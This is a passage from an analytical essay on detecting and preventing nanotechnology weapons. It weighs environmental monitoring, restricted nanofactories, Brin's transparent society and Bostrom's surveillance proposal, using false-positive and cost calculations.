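In his second message, Finney raised a more serious objection. Suppose an attacker scattered billions of dormant replicators around the world before any of them began to grow. By Finney's arithmetic, the heat output that would warm the Earth by 4°C is only six or seven doublings away from the output that would boil its surface water. At 100 seconds per doubling, that takes about ten minutes. His rounding slightly overstates the number of doublings. Freitas's formula gives between five and six, or about nine minutes. Either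 time is too short to be of much use to a defender.

The heat output would grow over these minutes, but the planet would take longer to warm. Freitas's figure for the heat capacity of the atmosphere implies that the output in the 4°C case would take about three weeks to warm the air by that much. This makes average temperature an even worse alarm, because fast replicators could finish multiplying before it rose noticeably, so a useful system would have to find small hot spots.

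Bradbury thought existing infrared sensors could detect the replicators' heat. He also proposed a worldwide network of briefcase-sized mass spectrometers, instruments that identify chemicals by the mass of their molecules, to sample air and water for by-products such as nitrogen oxides. Eugene Leitl objected that satellites need a clear line of sight, and that a sensible attacker would have the replicators spread quietly before doing anything noticeable. On another list, Peter McCluskey argued that replicators need not convert everything they killed. One that turned a tenth of the local biomass into copies and stored the rest in a "stomach" could spread destruction about ten times as fast while giving off the same heat.

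McCluskey and Finney both complained that the paper treats detection as the hard part. People have often seen wildfires and invasions early and still failed to stop them. A later message in the thread noted that defenders might destroy a few hundred hot spots, but not billions. Bradbury suggested using nuclear weapons as a last resort and then rebuilding the planet, which lends some support to the criticism that detection is not the hard part.

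### Replicators in the sea and air

Replicators might also grow out of sight before they attacked life on land. The methane stored under the sea along the edges of the continents contains around ten times as much carbon as all living things. Freitas calls replicators that grew there "gray plankton" and calculates when their heat would become noticeable.

In his example, instruments can recognise an unnatural change of 1°C over the bottom 100 metres of water. Given how well seawater conducts heat, that change corresponds to 0.005 watts from each square metre of seabed, or about 2 × 10¹² watts from the whole ocean floor. Replicators that copied themselves every 1,000 seconds and released 100 megajoules per kilogram would produce this much heat once they weighed about 20 million kilograms in total. By then, they would have used less than a billionth of the ocean's available carbon.

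Growing from a billionth to the whole requires about 30 doublings, which would take a little over eight hours if nothing else slowed the replicators. The calculation is also for still water. Currents would carry heat away, so the instruments would probably not show the same change until there were many more replicators. Freitas suggests sampling the seabed directly as well, but at the point of detection the bottom millimetre of water would hold about as many natural cells as replicators, and the samplers would have to tell them apart.

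The margin is even smaller for airborne replicators that build themselves from gases in the air and run on sunlight. Nobody knows whether such machines are possible, since most designs need other elements too. If they are possible, Freitas calculates that the descendants of a single one could dim the sun by 1 per cent, enough for instruments to detect, after 1.85 days and block it completely after 2.0 days. That would leave about three and a half hours to respond, or about 14 hours with much more sensitive dust monitors. Freitas proposes clearing the air with fine nets carried by tiny robots, which he thinks could sweep the whole atmosphere in a day. Finney observed that if the nets missed any replicators, the defenders would have to start again.

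### What environmental monitoring can and cannot find

The paper ends with three recommendations from Freitas. The first is an immediate international moratorium on building autonomous replicators that forage for their own materials, with an exception for software simulations. The second is continuous infrared surveillance of the Earth's surface by geostationary satellites, to track biomass and investigate any hot spot that develops quickly. This could begin as an extension of existing climate satellites. The third is long-term research into defences and, as the technology develops, a worldwide system to monitor changes in greenhouse gases, photograph the surface at many wavelengths, and sample land, sea and air for replicators.

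Satellites that measure the temperature of forests reveal almost nothing about anyone's private life, and they would be useful to climatologists even if replicators never appeared. But more ambitious systems would be very intrusive. To catch replicators that multiply quietly before they attack, Freitas imagines 10²¹ microscopic robots that would enter every non-bacterial cell on Earth about once a year. In another example, 100 billion robots patrol a single human body and check each cell every day. Such a network would collect more information about people than any camera. Finney added that it would be among the most advanced uses of nanotechnology imaginable, so dangerous replicators could arrive long before the network was ready. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced technology, agreed.

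The method also gives no warning of a weapon made in a closed room, because it is designed to detect something that grows in the open. Better outdoor sensors would not remove this limit. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, a nanofactory that made ten kilograms of small drones would release about 280 kilowatt-hours of heat. Spread over a day, that is about the output of six room heaters, which no satellite could distinguish from ordinary heating.

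Inspectors could point heat sensors at houses, but then they would be watching people. In 2001 the US Supreme Court ruled that police who used a thermal imager to look for cannabis lamps in a home had conducted a search that required a warrant.

Chemical traces sometimes escape from buildings. Japanese police found residues from sarin in soil near Aum Shinrikyo's compound months before the sect attacked the Tokyo subway, but this warning did not prevent the attack. A sealed nanofactory would release much less of such traces than the sect's chemical plant did.

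What happens in closed rooms matters more if runaway replicators are not the main danger. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Gray Goo is a Small Issue* (2003) calls fear of them more of a public issue than a scientific problem. If that is right, Freitas's satellites would guard against the less likely threat, and someone would also have to watch manufacturing.

### Factories that make only approved products

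A chapter of *Unbounding the Future*, from the Foresight Institute, suggests dividing nanomachines into approved products and experimental devices. Once a device had passed inspection, special-purpose machines could make it cheaply for everyone, but those machines could not make anything else or copy themselves. People would then have little reason to break the rules to get what they wanted.

Experiments would take place in sealed laboratories so small that, to the machines inside, a wall one centimetre thick would be like a wall kilometres thick to a person. Researchers could build anything, even something deliberately dangerous, as long as only information left the laboratory. Many of them could work from the other side of the country.

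This arrangement would contain an escaped replicator very well. It would be less effective against weapons, because a weapon-maker would want to take out information. According to the chapter, laboratories would also keep their customers' work confidential. A researcher could perfect a weapon inside, leave with the design, and need only an unrestricted machine to build it.

Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder, who founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, worked out controls for a more versatile machine in *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (2003). They proposed a home nanofactory about the size of a microwave oven. Unlike the machines in *Unbounding the Future*, it could copy itself, but each copy would have the same restrictions.

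The simplest restriction would be to limit a nanofactory to a fixed list of products. Phoenix and Treder think that would be too limited to be useful, and somebody might take the machine apart and change the list. They prefer a nanofactory that needs a central controller's permission each time it makes something. Each approved design would carry a cryptographic signature, a code that nobody could produce without a secret key, and the nanofactory would not make any design without one. The controller could also set conditions. For example, a medical tool might require a doctor's request, and only the inventor could make an untested product.

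A nanofactory could also report attempts to open it, which Phoenix and Treder say would lead to the owner's "immediate arrest". A nanofactory that lost its connection would permanently disable itself. The controller would know where each machine was and could shut down every machine of a given model if somebody found a flaw in that model.

To leave room for invention, designers would work with blocks of about a billion atoms, each smaller than a bacterium. A block might contain a motor or a computer but no tools for assembling molecules, so nobody could combine blocks into a new nanofactory. Software could approve many designs after checking their stored energy, strength and computing power.

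The blocks are a better safeguard against illicit factories than against ordinary weapons, because a small drone needs motors, a computer and a battery, just as a toy does. Phoenix and Treder accept that some products would need their own restrictions, and would send doubtful ones to human examiners. The examiners would have to judge a product's possible uses as well as its intended one.

This system would be less intrusive than listening to conversations, but it would hardly be private. If people made most of their possessions at home, the controller's records would include their medicines, their hobbies and anything they had tried to invent.

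### Controlling designs and materials

The raw materials for replicating machines would be common, but engineers could design the machines to need something scarce. The Foresight Guidelines, a voluntary code that Freitas and Merkle helped to draft, suggest making them depend on a single fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature. An escaped machine would soon run out of it. Inspectors could also track who made and bought the substance, much as they do with nuclear material, without learning anything about anyone else.

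Another method in the Guidelines is to keep a machine's instructions outside it and broadcast them, so that the machine stops when the signal does. The Guidelines also recommend blueprints encrypted so that a copying error garbles them, automatic records of replicating systems' activity, and built-in expiry dates. They would restrict the tools for developing molecular manufacturing to responsible groups, while leaving most finished products freely available.

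These measures work well against accidents and against people who can only get machines that have the safeguards. They do not restrain someone who can design a machine without them, such as a replicator that does not depend on a vitamin.

Controlling the design files would be harder. A nanofactory can reject an unsigned weapon design, but the file would still exist. To find every copy, inspectors would have to search private computers and messages, and they could still miss one on a memory stick.

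The Guidelines have never been legally binding. In 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that called for a study of standards for self-replicating machines, including encryption and defensive technologies. The final Act called only for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible.

### One unrestricted machine

All these controls work only if weapon-makers have no access to an unrestricted nanofactory. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (Phoenix, 2003) concludes that a nanofactory should be able to duplicate itself. Phoenix and Treder cite Drexler's calculation that a tabletop factory could do so in an hour. One stolen or modified machine could therefore multiply quickly. The copies would run without the controller's permission, and switching off the licensed machines would not affect them.

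Somebody could obtain the first unrestricted nanofactory in several ways. A hacker might defeat the locks on a restricted one. An employee of the controller might sign a forbidden design or sell the secret key. A government would probably keep unrestricted machines for its own armed forces, and one might go missing. Another group could develop a nanofactory independently, which Phoenix and Treder think would be far easier after the first project had succeeded. They therefore want the restricted version to be cheap and widely available, so that fewer people have a motive to build their own. That should reduce demand from people who want better shoes or medicines, but not from somebody who wants a weapon.

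Phoenix and Treder believe engineers could make the controls "virtually unbreakable", and they point to the cryptography in smart cards and digital rights management. But programmers had broken the encryption on DVDs by 1999, and people have repeatedly removed the restrictions from phones and games consoles. The companies selling these products could tolerate some piracy, but a nanofactory's controls would have to withstand every attack, because a single success could be copied.

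A continuous connection and the threat of arrest would help, since an attacker could not practise safely on a networked machine. But the attacker would need to succeed only once, perhaps in a country where the police did not respond. Even Treder sounded less confident when writing about states, warning in *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* (2005) that governments could track nanotechnology arms programmes less easily than nuclear ones.

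*Unbounding the Future* assumes that somebody will eventually evade the regulations, and says that their main purpose is to gain time for developing defences such as active shields. That is a good reason to restrict nanofactories from the beginning, even if the restrictions will not last for ever.

### Why this leads to watching people

If an unrestricted nanofactory exists and no defence is ready, the less intrusive methods can detect little, because the machine is indoors, reports to no one, and runs on common materials and a copied file. Any early warning would have to come from watching the person who uses it.

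Bostrom's argument about the apocalyptic residual also supports broad surveillance. If almost anyone could be the attacker, a system that watched only known suspects would probably miss somebody. But he wanted protection against any technology of this kind, not just nanotechnology.

A defence against one known technology can be more selective. Christiano (2018), in *Surveil things, not people*, accepts that one person's share of the world's resources might some day be enough to destroy the world, but prefers to monitor objects. For nanotechnology, the obvious object to monitor is any machine that can assemble molecules. While these machines are large, rare and difficult to make, watching them could achieve most of what watching people would, while intruding much less on privacy. The argument for watching everybody is strong only if the machines become small and common, and some of them escape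 control.

Watchers would have to know what to look for. Even if the restrictions on factories failed to prevent violations, they could help watchers detect them by turning otherwise ordinary behaviour into evidence. If every lawful nanofactory were registered, owning an unregistered one would be suspicious. So would cutting a machine's connection, trying to open its case, collecting unsigned designs, buying the controlled "vitamin" without a licence, or building experimental devices outside a sealed laboratory. The Foresight chapter likewise says that clear rules would separate legitimate work from illegitimate work.

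Without them, a weapon-maker and a hobbyist would look much alike. Both might read about chemistry, leave a machine running all night and test small flying devices in a field. Watchers would have to infer their intentions from messages, purchases, friendships or past threats, and even a low error rate would produce many mistakes in a population of billions. Groups are easier to detect than individuals because their members have to recruit and talk to one another. Somebody working alone, with a complete design and an unrestricted machine, might do nothing unusual until the weapon was ready. To catch that person beforehand, watchers would need to see inside the room where the work was happening, and because they would not know which room that was, they would have to watch every room.

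## David Brin's transparent society

A government that could see into every room would be very hard to restrain. David Brin proposes giving everyone the same view the government has, including a view of the government itself. He had street cameras and databases in mind. Such a society might keep its officials more honest, but it would have little chance of catching someone who built a weapon at home.

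### Two cities

In *The Challenge of an Open Society*, the opening chapter of his 1998 book, Brin imagines two cities ten or twenty years in the future. Both have tiny cameras on every lamp post and almost no street crime. In the first city, the pictures go only to the police. In the second, anyone can call up any camera on a wristwatch television. A woman out walking at night checks that nobody is waiting round the corner, and an officer arresting a shoplifter is careful to follow the rules because any number of strangers may be watching. Citizens can also look into police headquarters, including the room where officers monitor the cameras.

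Brin thinks these are the only two choices, because cameras will spread whatever the law says. By the late 1990s, engineers could make a video camera's electronics smaller than a sugar cube, and the price of a disguised camera had fallen from $2,500 to $399. If a law banned such devices, he expects that the rich, the powerful and the police would go on using them in secret, and only ordinary people would be without them. But later in the chapter he says it is still unclear whether any one future is likely, and he hopes people can keep both their freedom and some privacy.

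Brin prefers the second city because he believes criticism is the only cure for error that people have found, and leaders hate to hear it. Officials who control what others can see will therefore hide their mistakes and repeat them. He does not think constitutions prevent this by themselves. Nearly every new nation in Latin America copied the checks and balances of the United States, he writes, and none stayed consistently free. In his view, North America did better because its people had a habit of distrusting authority. The cameras in the second city would likewise do little good unless courts, reporters and voters acted on what they saw.

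Brin also argues that openness can protect privacy. Diners in a crowded restaurant rarely stare at one another, partly because other people would notice. If the owner put paper screens between the tables, a snooper could poke a hole in one and watch without being caught.

### What Brin says about weapons

Brin wrote more directly about cheap means of mass destruction in *Singularities and Nightmares*, his essay for the 2006 collection on molecular manufacturing. He imagines biochemical laboratories shrinking as computers did, until people can have one at home. He considers four broad outcomes for civilization: it destroys itself, it comes safely through explosive technological progress, machines or a new elite take over, or people retreat into a more traditional society that discourages exploration. He recommends trying to anticipate disasters and building a society that can recover from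 those nobody foresaw.

Brin does not want to ban dangerous research. According to the Potomac Institute's *CReST Bold Ideas Seminars*, he told one audience that people who pass laws to limit risk think they are protecting themselves but are really banning the technology of the future.

In a later seminar, which James Risberg summarised for the Foresight Institute as *Transparent Society & Sousveillance*, Brin discussed the idea that "small kills all", meaning that technology may let small groups do enormous damage. He said Chinese intellectuals use this danger to justify a pyramid-shaped society, in which a central authority watches for the anomaly that could kill everyone. He replied that such societies are stable but "stupid", because nobody below can correct the people at the top. He claimed that 90 per cent of a society's error detection happens between equals, though the summary gives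 no source.

Brin's alternative is sousveillance, or watching from below, in which citizens monitor officials and institutions. He admitted that it could lead to a different kind of oppression, in which 51 per cent of the population openly votes to suppress the other 49. His remedy is a culture that dislikes nosiness more than almost anything else, so that the public sides with people who tell others to mind their own business.

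Other writers have made stronger claims for openness as a defence against weapons. Reason's *Nowhere to Hide?*, a review of Brin's book, cites Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack as a sign that openness is becoming more useful for physical safety. Scientific American's *Grassroots spying might make world peace possible* proposes a public intelligence website where anyone could post satellite images, sensor readings and records of people buying possible weapons components. The Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* goes further, arguing that detecting the misuse of nanotechnology would take "almost unimaginable surveillance levels" because the processes are so small. This would require sensors that Brin's second city does not have, and the Foresight Institute suggests encrypting what they collect.

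### More observers

Openness might stop weapon-makers by letting more people watch, exposing dangerous work early, and deterring those who fear being seen.

Brin's best example of the first is the attack of 11 September 2001. His transparency page summarises an essay in which he argues that ordinary citizens, armed mainly with information, were the most effective defenders that day. Passengers on the fourth hijacked aircraft learned by telephone that others had hit buildings. They attacked the hijackers, and the aircraft crashed in a field in Pennsylvania instead of reaching its target, killing everyone on board. No agency could have reacted as quickly. But the passengers were in the same cabin as the attackers, and they acted only after the hijacking had begun.

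Cameras are much less useful when nobody knows where to look. If one camera followed each person, everyone in the world would have to watch 24 hours a day to see all the footage. If everyone watched for an hour a day, they would see about 4 per cent of it, and most would presumably choose to watch their children, former partners or celebrities. At the 2013 Boston Marathon, two brothers carried bombs in backpacks through a crowd full of cameras, and nobody stopped them. The footage helped investigators identify them afterwards, while amateurs studying the event online wrongly accused a missing student.

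Brin's protections for privacy would make weapon-makers even harder to catch. Restaurant manners work because diners choose not to look at one another, but catching a weapon-maker depends on people paying attention to what their neighbours do. In a culture that despised nosiness, people would disapprove of anyone who asked why a neighbour's garage light was on all night.

The greater difficulty is that the second city has no cameras where weapons could be made. Brin bans them from some indoor spaces and calls homes "sacrosanct". He says he would not trade the essential privacy of the home for security, and he leaves open when cameras should be allowed indoors. Street cameras might show someone carrying an unboxed nanofactory into a house, but not what the person made with it. To solve this, Brin would have to allow cameras in every home and give up the privacy that he says openness protects.

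If everyone had access to the cameras, attackers would too. Brin wonders whether felons should lose access, since they could use the cameras to follow people home. Plotters could also use them to study a target or see whether the police were coming. Barring felons would not stop a plotter who had never committed a crime.

### Early exposure

Brin's second mechanism works best against mistakes. In an interview with Gizmodo, he pointed out that the disasters in popular fiction tend to come from secret projects that escape criticism. A real example is the 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk, which killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not admit the cause until 1992. If outsiders had been able to inspect the plant, they might have noticed the danger beforehand, or at least helped doctors treat the victims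 sooner.

The same reasoning applies to companies and governments that develop molecular manufacturing. Outside experts could check whether a new machine could copy itself or whether a safeguard worked. They could also watch the organisations most likely to lose an unrestricted nanofactory, such as an army or the company that approved everyone else's designs. This would improve security without putting cameras in private homes.

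But complete openness would be dangerous in such places. A camera in the wrong room could reveal a weapon design or the secret key that authorises products. The managers would have a good reason to keep some things hidden, and they could also use it to hide their mistakes. Somebody would have to decide which secrets were legitimate, and Brin's principle of universal access does not settle who.

Criticism is also of little use against someone who wants to do harm. A careless engineer may be grateful to hear about a flaw, or may at least have an employer who will fix it. But a weapon-maker working alone has no reason to show anyone the design, and intends the destruction that critics would warn about.

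### Deterrence and the alibi archive

The third mechanism is deterrence, and even for ordinary crime the evidence is weaker than Brin believed in 1998. He reported that crime in the surveilled areas of King's Lynn, England, had fallen to a seventieth of its former level. In 2019, Eric Piza and colleagues combined forty years of evaluations and found that cameras reduced crime by about 13 per cent on average, with the clearest benefits in car parks and no significant effect on violent crime.

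A more thorough form of deterrence appears in Robert Sawyer's novel *Hominids* (2002), set partly in a parallel world where every Neanderthal has an implant that records everything the wearer does and sends it to an "alibi archive". Wearers can view their own recordings at any time, but other people can see them only if the authorities are investigating a crime. Unlike the surveillance in Brin's second city, the archive covers the inside of every home, and very few people are allowed to view it.

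The system would therefore solve the problem of secret indoor work in one sense, since a record of the work would exist. But nobody would open the record until they had a reason to suspect the person, and if the weapon-maker was careful, that might be after the attack. Sawyer's plot also depends on a gap in the system. When a physicist vanishes from a laboratory deep underground, his partner has no recording to clear him of murder, because rock blocked the signals from the implants. A weapon-maker could seek out such a place.

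Freitas objects that an archive cannot deter people who are willing to die. They do not care if investigators later identify them, and a destructive enough attack might leave no investigators. The objection is serious because it applies to everyone in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual.

Deterrence might still work on the people around a suicidal attacker. The attacker may need somebody to sell an unrestricted machine, supply a design or keep quiet about a plan, and most of those people would want to avoid prison. An archive would make helping very risky. This protection would disappear once a nanofactory and a complete weapon design were easy to get, because the attacker would no longer need their help.

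The archive could stop a lone attacker only if a person or machine examined the recordings as they arrived. That would turn the alibi archive into the kind of central monitoring system Brin wanted to avoid.

### Schneier's objection and Brin's reply

Even if mutual watching cannot stop a weapon-maker, it might make other forms of surveillance safer by keeping the watchers under control. In *Privacy and Power* (2008), the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that it would not, because the two sides start with unequal power. A police officer who sees your identification can search databases, create a record about you or put you on a watch list, but you gain no comparable power by seeing the officer's identification. Similarly, it makes no sense for a patient who is asked to undress to tell the doctor to undress first.

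Schneier suggests thinking of a person's existing power as an exponent that determines the value of new information. For illustration, suppose a citizen has a power of 1, an official has a power of 2, and each knows two facts about the other. The information is worth 2¹ = 2 to the citizen and 2² = 4 to the official. If each then learns one more fact, the total is worth 3¹ = 3 to the citizen and 3² = 9 to the official. Both have disclosed the same amount, but the official's lead has grown from 2 to 6.

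Schneier wants cameras trained on the police and in the offices where lawmakers meet lobbyists. He argues that forced openness is generally good when imposed on government, because it narrows the gap in power between government and the public, but generally bad when imposed on everyone else, because it widens that gap.

Brin replies in *In Defense of a Transparent Society* that the same formula applies to secrets. If powerful people gain more from each new piece of information, they also gain more from each thing they can hide, and he finds their secrecy more frightening. He regards unequal power as the problem that modern free societies were invented to solve. They have done this partly by setting elites against one another, such as regulators against business magnates and unions against managers. Citizens can also raise their "exponent" by joining campaigning organisations, which combine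 their influence.

Brin then asks who would enforce a rule that only the powerful may be watched. Somebody would have to define "powerful", and he expects elites to write the definition and exploit every exception. He challenges Schneier to name one occasion in history when elites let anyone take away their ability to watch others.

That challenge is easier to answer than Brin suggests, because laws can restrict what officials see without blinding them completely. His own 1998 chapter lists police heat sensors among the technologies already eroding privacy, and the US Supreme Court restricted their use three years later. The ruling could not guarantee that every officer would obey it, but it made evidence from the sensors much harder to use in court.

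Brin is right that citizens need to be able to watch officials, and Schneier agrees with him. They disagree about whether citizens must become equally visible in return. Brin's reply does not show that they must. Campaigners can demand police records without publishing their own medical records, and they would probably be braver if they could keep those private.

Readers raised another difficulty in the comments on Schneier's essay. One, defending Brin, proposed that the police database record every search an officer made, so that anyone could check for abuse. Another replied that the public would have to trust the government not to keep a second list elsewhere, and asked why, if people could trust it that far, they couldn't trust it to protect their privacy in the first place.

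Brin's transparency would be especially hard to achieve in a search for nanotechnology weapons. The police would argue, with some justification, that plotters could avoid detection if they knew which signs the system looked for. The government would therefore have its strongest argument for secrecy in the programme that gave it the most power over its citizens. Brin advises opening information flows evenly, so that neither side gains an unfair advantage during the change, but in practice the cameras pointing at the public would probably come first.

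### Equal access and unequal understanding

Brin's proposal also assumes that people who can see the same pictures will learn much the same things from them. Dale Carrico, in *EIV. Truths to Power* (2005), criticises this assumption through a fable from Brin's book. In a kingdom where only one person in a hundred can see, the sighted begin to abuse their position. Some of the blind want to put out everybody's eyes, but a little girl tells people to eat the bitter fruit that gives sight and look for themselves.

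Carrico objects that people notice different things, interpret images differently, and have unequal influence over which interpretation prevails, so they can't simply be divided into the blind and the sighted. Brin suggests that fifty cameras at the assassination of President Kennedy might have settled the arguments about it. Carrico would first want to know whose cameras they were. If most belonged to people with a strong interest in one version of events, matching recordings would not be reassuring. An inconvenient recording can also go unnoticed among many distractions, even if nobody suppresses it.

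This criticism is especially strong for weapons that resemble ordinary products. A video of somebody assembling a small drone does not show whether it will carry a camera or a poison. An expert might notice an unusual valve that a neighbour would miss, but two experts might disagree about its purpose. More viewers would not settle the question unless some of them had the right knowledge.

The ability to analyse data in bulk is even less equally shared. The philosopher J. McKenzie Alexander (2024), in *The Open Society as an Enemy*, notes that the word "transparency" suggests a pane of glass, through which light passes both ways, while most information about people flows only into organisations. His example is the American retailer Target, which used customers' purchases of 25 products to estimate whether they were pregnant. One man complained that the company was sending his teenage daughter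 coupons for baby clothes, and then found out that she was pregnant.

Anybody behind the daughter in the queue could have seen what she bought, but Target could draw the conclusion because it had the records of many other customers and a statistician to compare them. Opening all those records to the public would help, but a government or a large company would still have more computers and analysts than a citizens' group. Cheap AI might narrow this gap by letting volunteers search thousands of hours of video from a police station, though it would also let the police search everyone else's video.

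### Evidence on watching officials

Studies of police body cameras come closest to testing whether officials behave better when someone may be watching. In 2012 the police in Rialto, California, began a year-long trial in which officers wore cameras on randomly chosen shifts. Officers used force about half as often on those shifts, and complaints against the police fell by nearly 90 per cent from the year before.

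A later randomised trial of body cameras, with more than 2,000 officers in Washington, DC, found no detectable effect on complaints or the use of force. In 2020 Cynthia Lum and colleagues reviewed thirty evaluations and found no consistent effect on the use of force. Complaints fell, but it was unclear whether officers were behaving better or people were reporting bad behaviour less often.

Who controls the camera may explain part of the difference. Barak Ariel, who worked on the Rialto trial, and colleagues compared results from several police forces in 2016. Use of force fell where officers kept their cameras on throughout an encounter and rose where they chose when to record. The researchers had not randomly assigned officers to follow the rules, so the comparison is only suggestive. But it fits Brin's view that people in power should not control the evidence about themselves. In most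 places the police also keep the recordings, which makes body cameras closer to his first city than to his second.

Recordings by citizens are closer to what Brin proposed, though the evidence is mostly individual cases. Schneier describes Erik Crespo, a 17-year-old murder suspect in New York who secretly recorded his interrogation on an MP3 player. The detective had denied under oath that the interrogation took place. Prosecutors then offered Crespo seven years in prison instead of fifteen and charged the detective with perjury. In 2020 a teenager in Minneapolis filmed the police officer Derek Chauvin kneeling on George Floyd's neck. The first police statement had described Floyd's death as a medical incident, and a jury later convicted Chauvin of murder. These cases show that a recording can discredit a false official account, but not how often this happens, since recordings that changed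 nothing rarely become famous.

This evidence supports outside scrutiny of anyone who runs a surveillance system or keeps dangerous machines, but it is much less relevant to stopping a private attack. Crespo and the teenager in Minneapolis were present and knew whom to record, and a court could act on the recording months later. Somebody making a weapon alone would have no witness to record them, and if the weapon were a replicator, a recording that surfaced months later would come too late.

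## A central monitoring system and its false alarms

Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon would examine recordings of everyone on Earth in real time, before any crime had taken place. Its name comes from Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison in which one guard could see into every cell. Governments could probably afford to run it. But plotters would be so rare that even a very accurate system would accuse far more innocent people than guilty ones, and it might still miss a real plotter.

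### How the High-tech Panopticon would work

Bostrom describes a procedure with five steps:

1. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with microphones and with cameras pointing in several directions. People may take it off only where other sensors can watch them, which includes most buildings and vehicles.
2. The tag continuously uploads encrypted sound and video.
3. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive, using hand movements, nearby objects and other clues to classify what the wearer is doing.
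4. If something looks suspicious, the AI sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", a vast office complex that never closes, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens.
5. The officer can speak to the wearer through the tag and ask for an explanation or a better view, or can send an inspector, a drone or a police unit. Police may arrest someone who ignores repeated warnings.

Bostrom says the details are only for illustration. He chose the Orwellian names deliberately, as a reminder of all the ways a state could use such a system. Glasses could replace the necklace. In another variant, the AI sends anonymised footage to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities see it only if at least ten of them think it deserves investigation.

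The tag would remove the main weakness of Brin's street cameras, because it would go indoors with its wearer. It would also make encryption much less useful, because the authorities could watch what people typed and read on their screens. They might catch somebody opening a stolen weapon design. Once the nanofactory was running, though, the tag's cameras would show only a closed box, and the owner could be elsewhere when the weapon was finished.

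Bostrom acknowledges that success would depend on how long an attack took to prepare, how visible the preparations were, and whether they looked different from things people should be free to do. He thinks a state that made full use of existing technology could deal with a considerable share of Type-1 vulnerabilities, but nanofactories would be among the harder cases.

### What it would cost

Bostrom calculates that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the system cost about $140 per person per year. He thinks the price might fall to that level, and he doesn't itemise the figure.

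Whether his percentage is right depends on how one measures GDP. Economists can convert each country's output into dollars at market exchange rates or at purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries and so gives a larger world total. The table uses GDP figures from the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) and rounded population estimates.

| Year | Population | Cost at $140 each | Share of GDP at market rates | Share at purchasing-power parity |
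|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 7.8 billion | $1.09 trillion | 1.23% | 0.78% |
| 2025 | 8.2 billion | $1.15 trillion | 0.97% | 0.55% |
| 2026 (projected) | 8.3 billion | $1.16 trillion | 0.92% | 0.52% |

When the article appeared in 2019, the claim was correct at purchasing-power parity, but at market rates the cost was slightly higher than claimed. Purchasing-power parity makes sense for the wages of local officers, but market rates are better for cameras and computer chips, which sell at similar prices around the world. By 2025, $140 was below 1 per cent on both measures, largely because of inflation. US consumer prices rose by about a quarter between 2019 and 2025, so $140 in 2019 was worth roughly $175 in 2025, which would still be about 1.2 per cent at market rates.

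Governments already spend about 2.5 per cent of world GDP on their armed forces, so a cost of this size would not rule the system out. It is harder to tell whether $140 would be enough. That leaves 1.6 cents an hour to cover the device, the data connection, the storage, the AI and the officers. Video at a modest one megabit per second would produce about 4 terabytes per person per year. For 8 billion people, that is several times the internet's total annual traffic in the mid-2020s. Tags that analysed the video themselves would send much less data, but each would cost more.

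Bostrom doesn't say whether his figure covers the sensors in buildings, the police visits, or compensation for people wrongly detained. The figure also leaves out lost time and lost freedom. He argues that the system could nearly eliminate many crimes and might pay for itself through savings on police, courts and prisons, but these benefits would depend on the system working as intended.

### Finding 8,000 people among 8 billion

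Bostrom's guess of one in a million would mean 8,000 plotters among 8 billion people. If the system detected 99 per cent of them in a year and wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 innocent people, it would catch 7,920 plotters and miss 80. It would also flag about 800,000 innocent people, or roughly 100 for each plotter it caught.

The chance that a flagged person really is a plotter follows from Bayes' rule:

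chance = (d × p) ÷ (d × p + f × (1 − p))

Here p is the share of plotters in the population, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate. The probability that a flagged person is a plotter is 0.98 per cent. That is almost 10,000 times the probability for someone picked at random, but plotters are so rare that the flagged person is still almost certainly innocent.

In a city of a million people, these figures would mean one plotter and about 100 false alarms a year, or two a week. A police force could investigate that many. Plotters the system misses are a more serious problem, at least for some weapons.

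If each plotter could destroy one city, reducing their number from 8,000 to 80 would be an enormous benefit. But if a single release of a replicator could devastate the world, the system would have to catch every plotter. If each has the same independent chance d of being detected, the chance of catching all 8,000 is d⁸⁰⁰⁰. At 99 per cent detection, that is about 1 in 10³⁵. Even odds require a detection rate of 0.5^(1/8,000), or about 99.991 per cent. If 8,000 new plotters appeared every year, a system that good would still fail, on average, in its second year. Surveillance alone is therefore least likely to stop replicators, even though they provide the strongest reason for watching everyone.

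Surveillance would work better combined with a defence. If active shields stopped 99 per cent of releases, there would be about a 45 per cent chance that none of the 80 plotters that surveillance missed would succeed.

The result also depends on Bostrom's guess about the number of plotters. Many people who would like to destroy civilization may never try. If only 80 were active in a given year, a system with a 99 per cent chance of detecting each one would have a 45 per cent chance of catching them all, even without shields. But it would still flag 800,000 innocent people, or about 10,000 for each plotter.

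These calculations assume that every country takes part. If a country of 80 million people refused, it would contain about 80 unwatched plotters, as many as the system missed everywhere else. Bostrom writes that even one state without adequate controls would be unacceptable for a weapon that could kill billions in a single use. He compares a state that refused to take part because its constitution protected privacy to a failed state that shelters pirates.

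### From yearly errors to daily alarms

A false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 per year is much harder to achieve than it sounds, because the AI would be judging people all day. The next table applies the same error rate to shorter periods. It assumes people are awake for 16 hours a day, each review takes ten minutes, and reviewers work eight-hour shifts.

| Chance of a false alarm per person | False alarms per day | Hours of review per day | Reviewers needed each day |
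|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 per year | 2,200 | 370 | 46 |
| 1 in 10,000 per day | 800,000 | 133,000 | 17,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 per waking minute | 770 million | 128 million | 16 million |

To keep to the yearly rate, an AI that made one judgement every waking minute could be wrong only once in 3.5 billion times.

Some people would set off far more false alarms than others. A chemist might trigger one every week, while an accountant might never do so. The system could be trained to ignore the chemist, but then a weapon built in the chemist's workshop would be more likely to escape detection. Frequent checks would help, since a plotter whom the AI missed once might do something more revealing later. They would help less against someone who already had a complete design and an unrestricted nanofactory, since that person might need only an afternoon to build the weapon.

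Faulty tags would add to the monitoring stations' work. If each tag stopped transmitting just once a year, the stations would have to check 22 million tags every day, any of which someone might have switched off on purpose.

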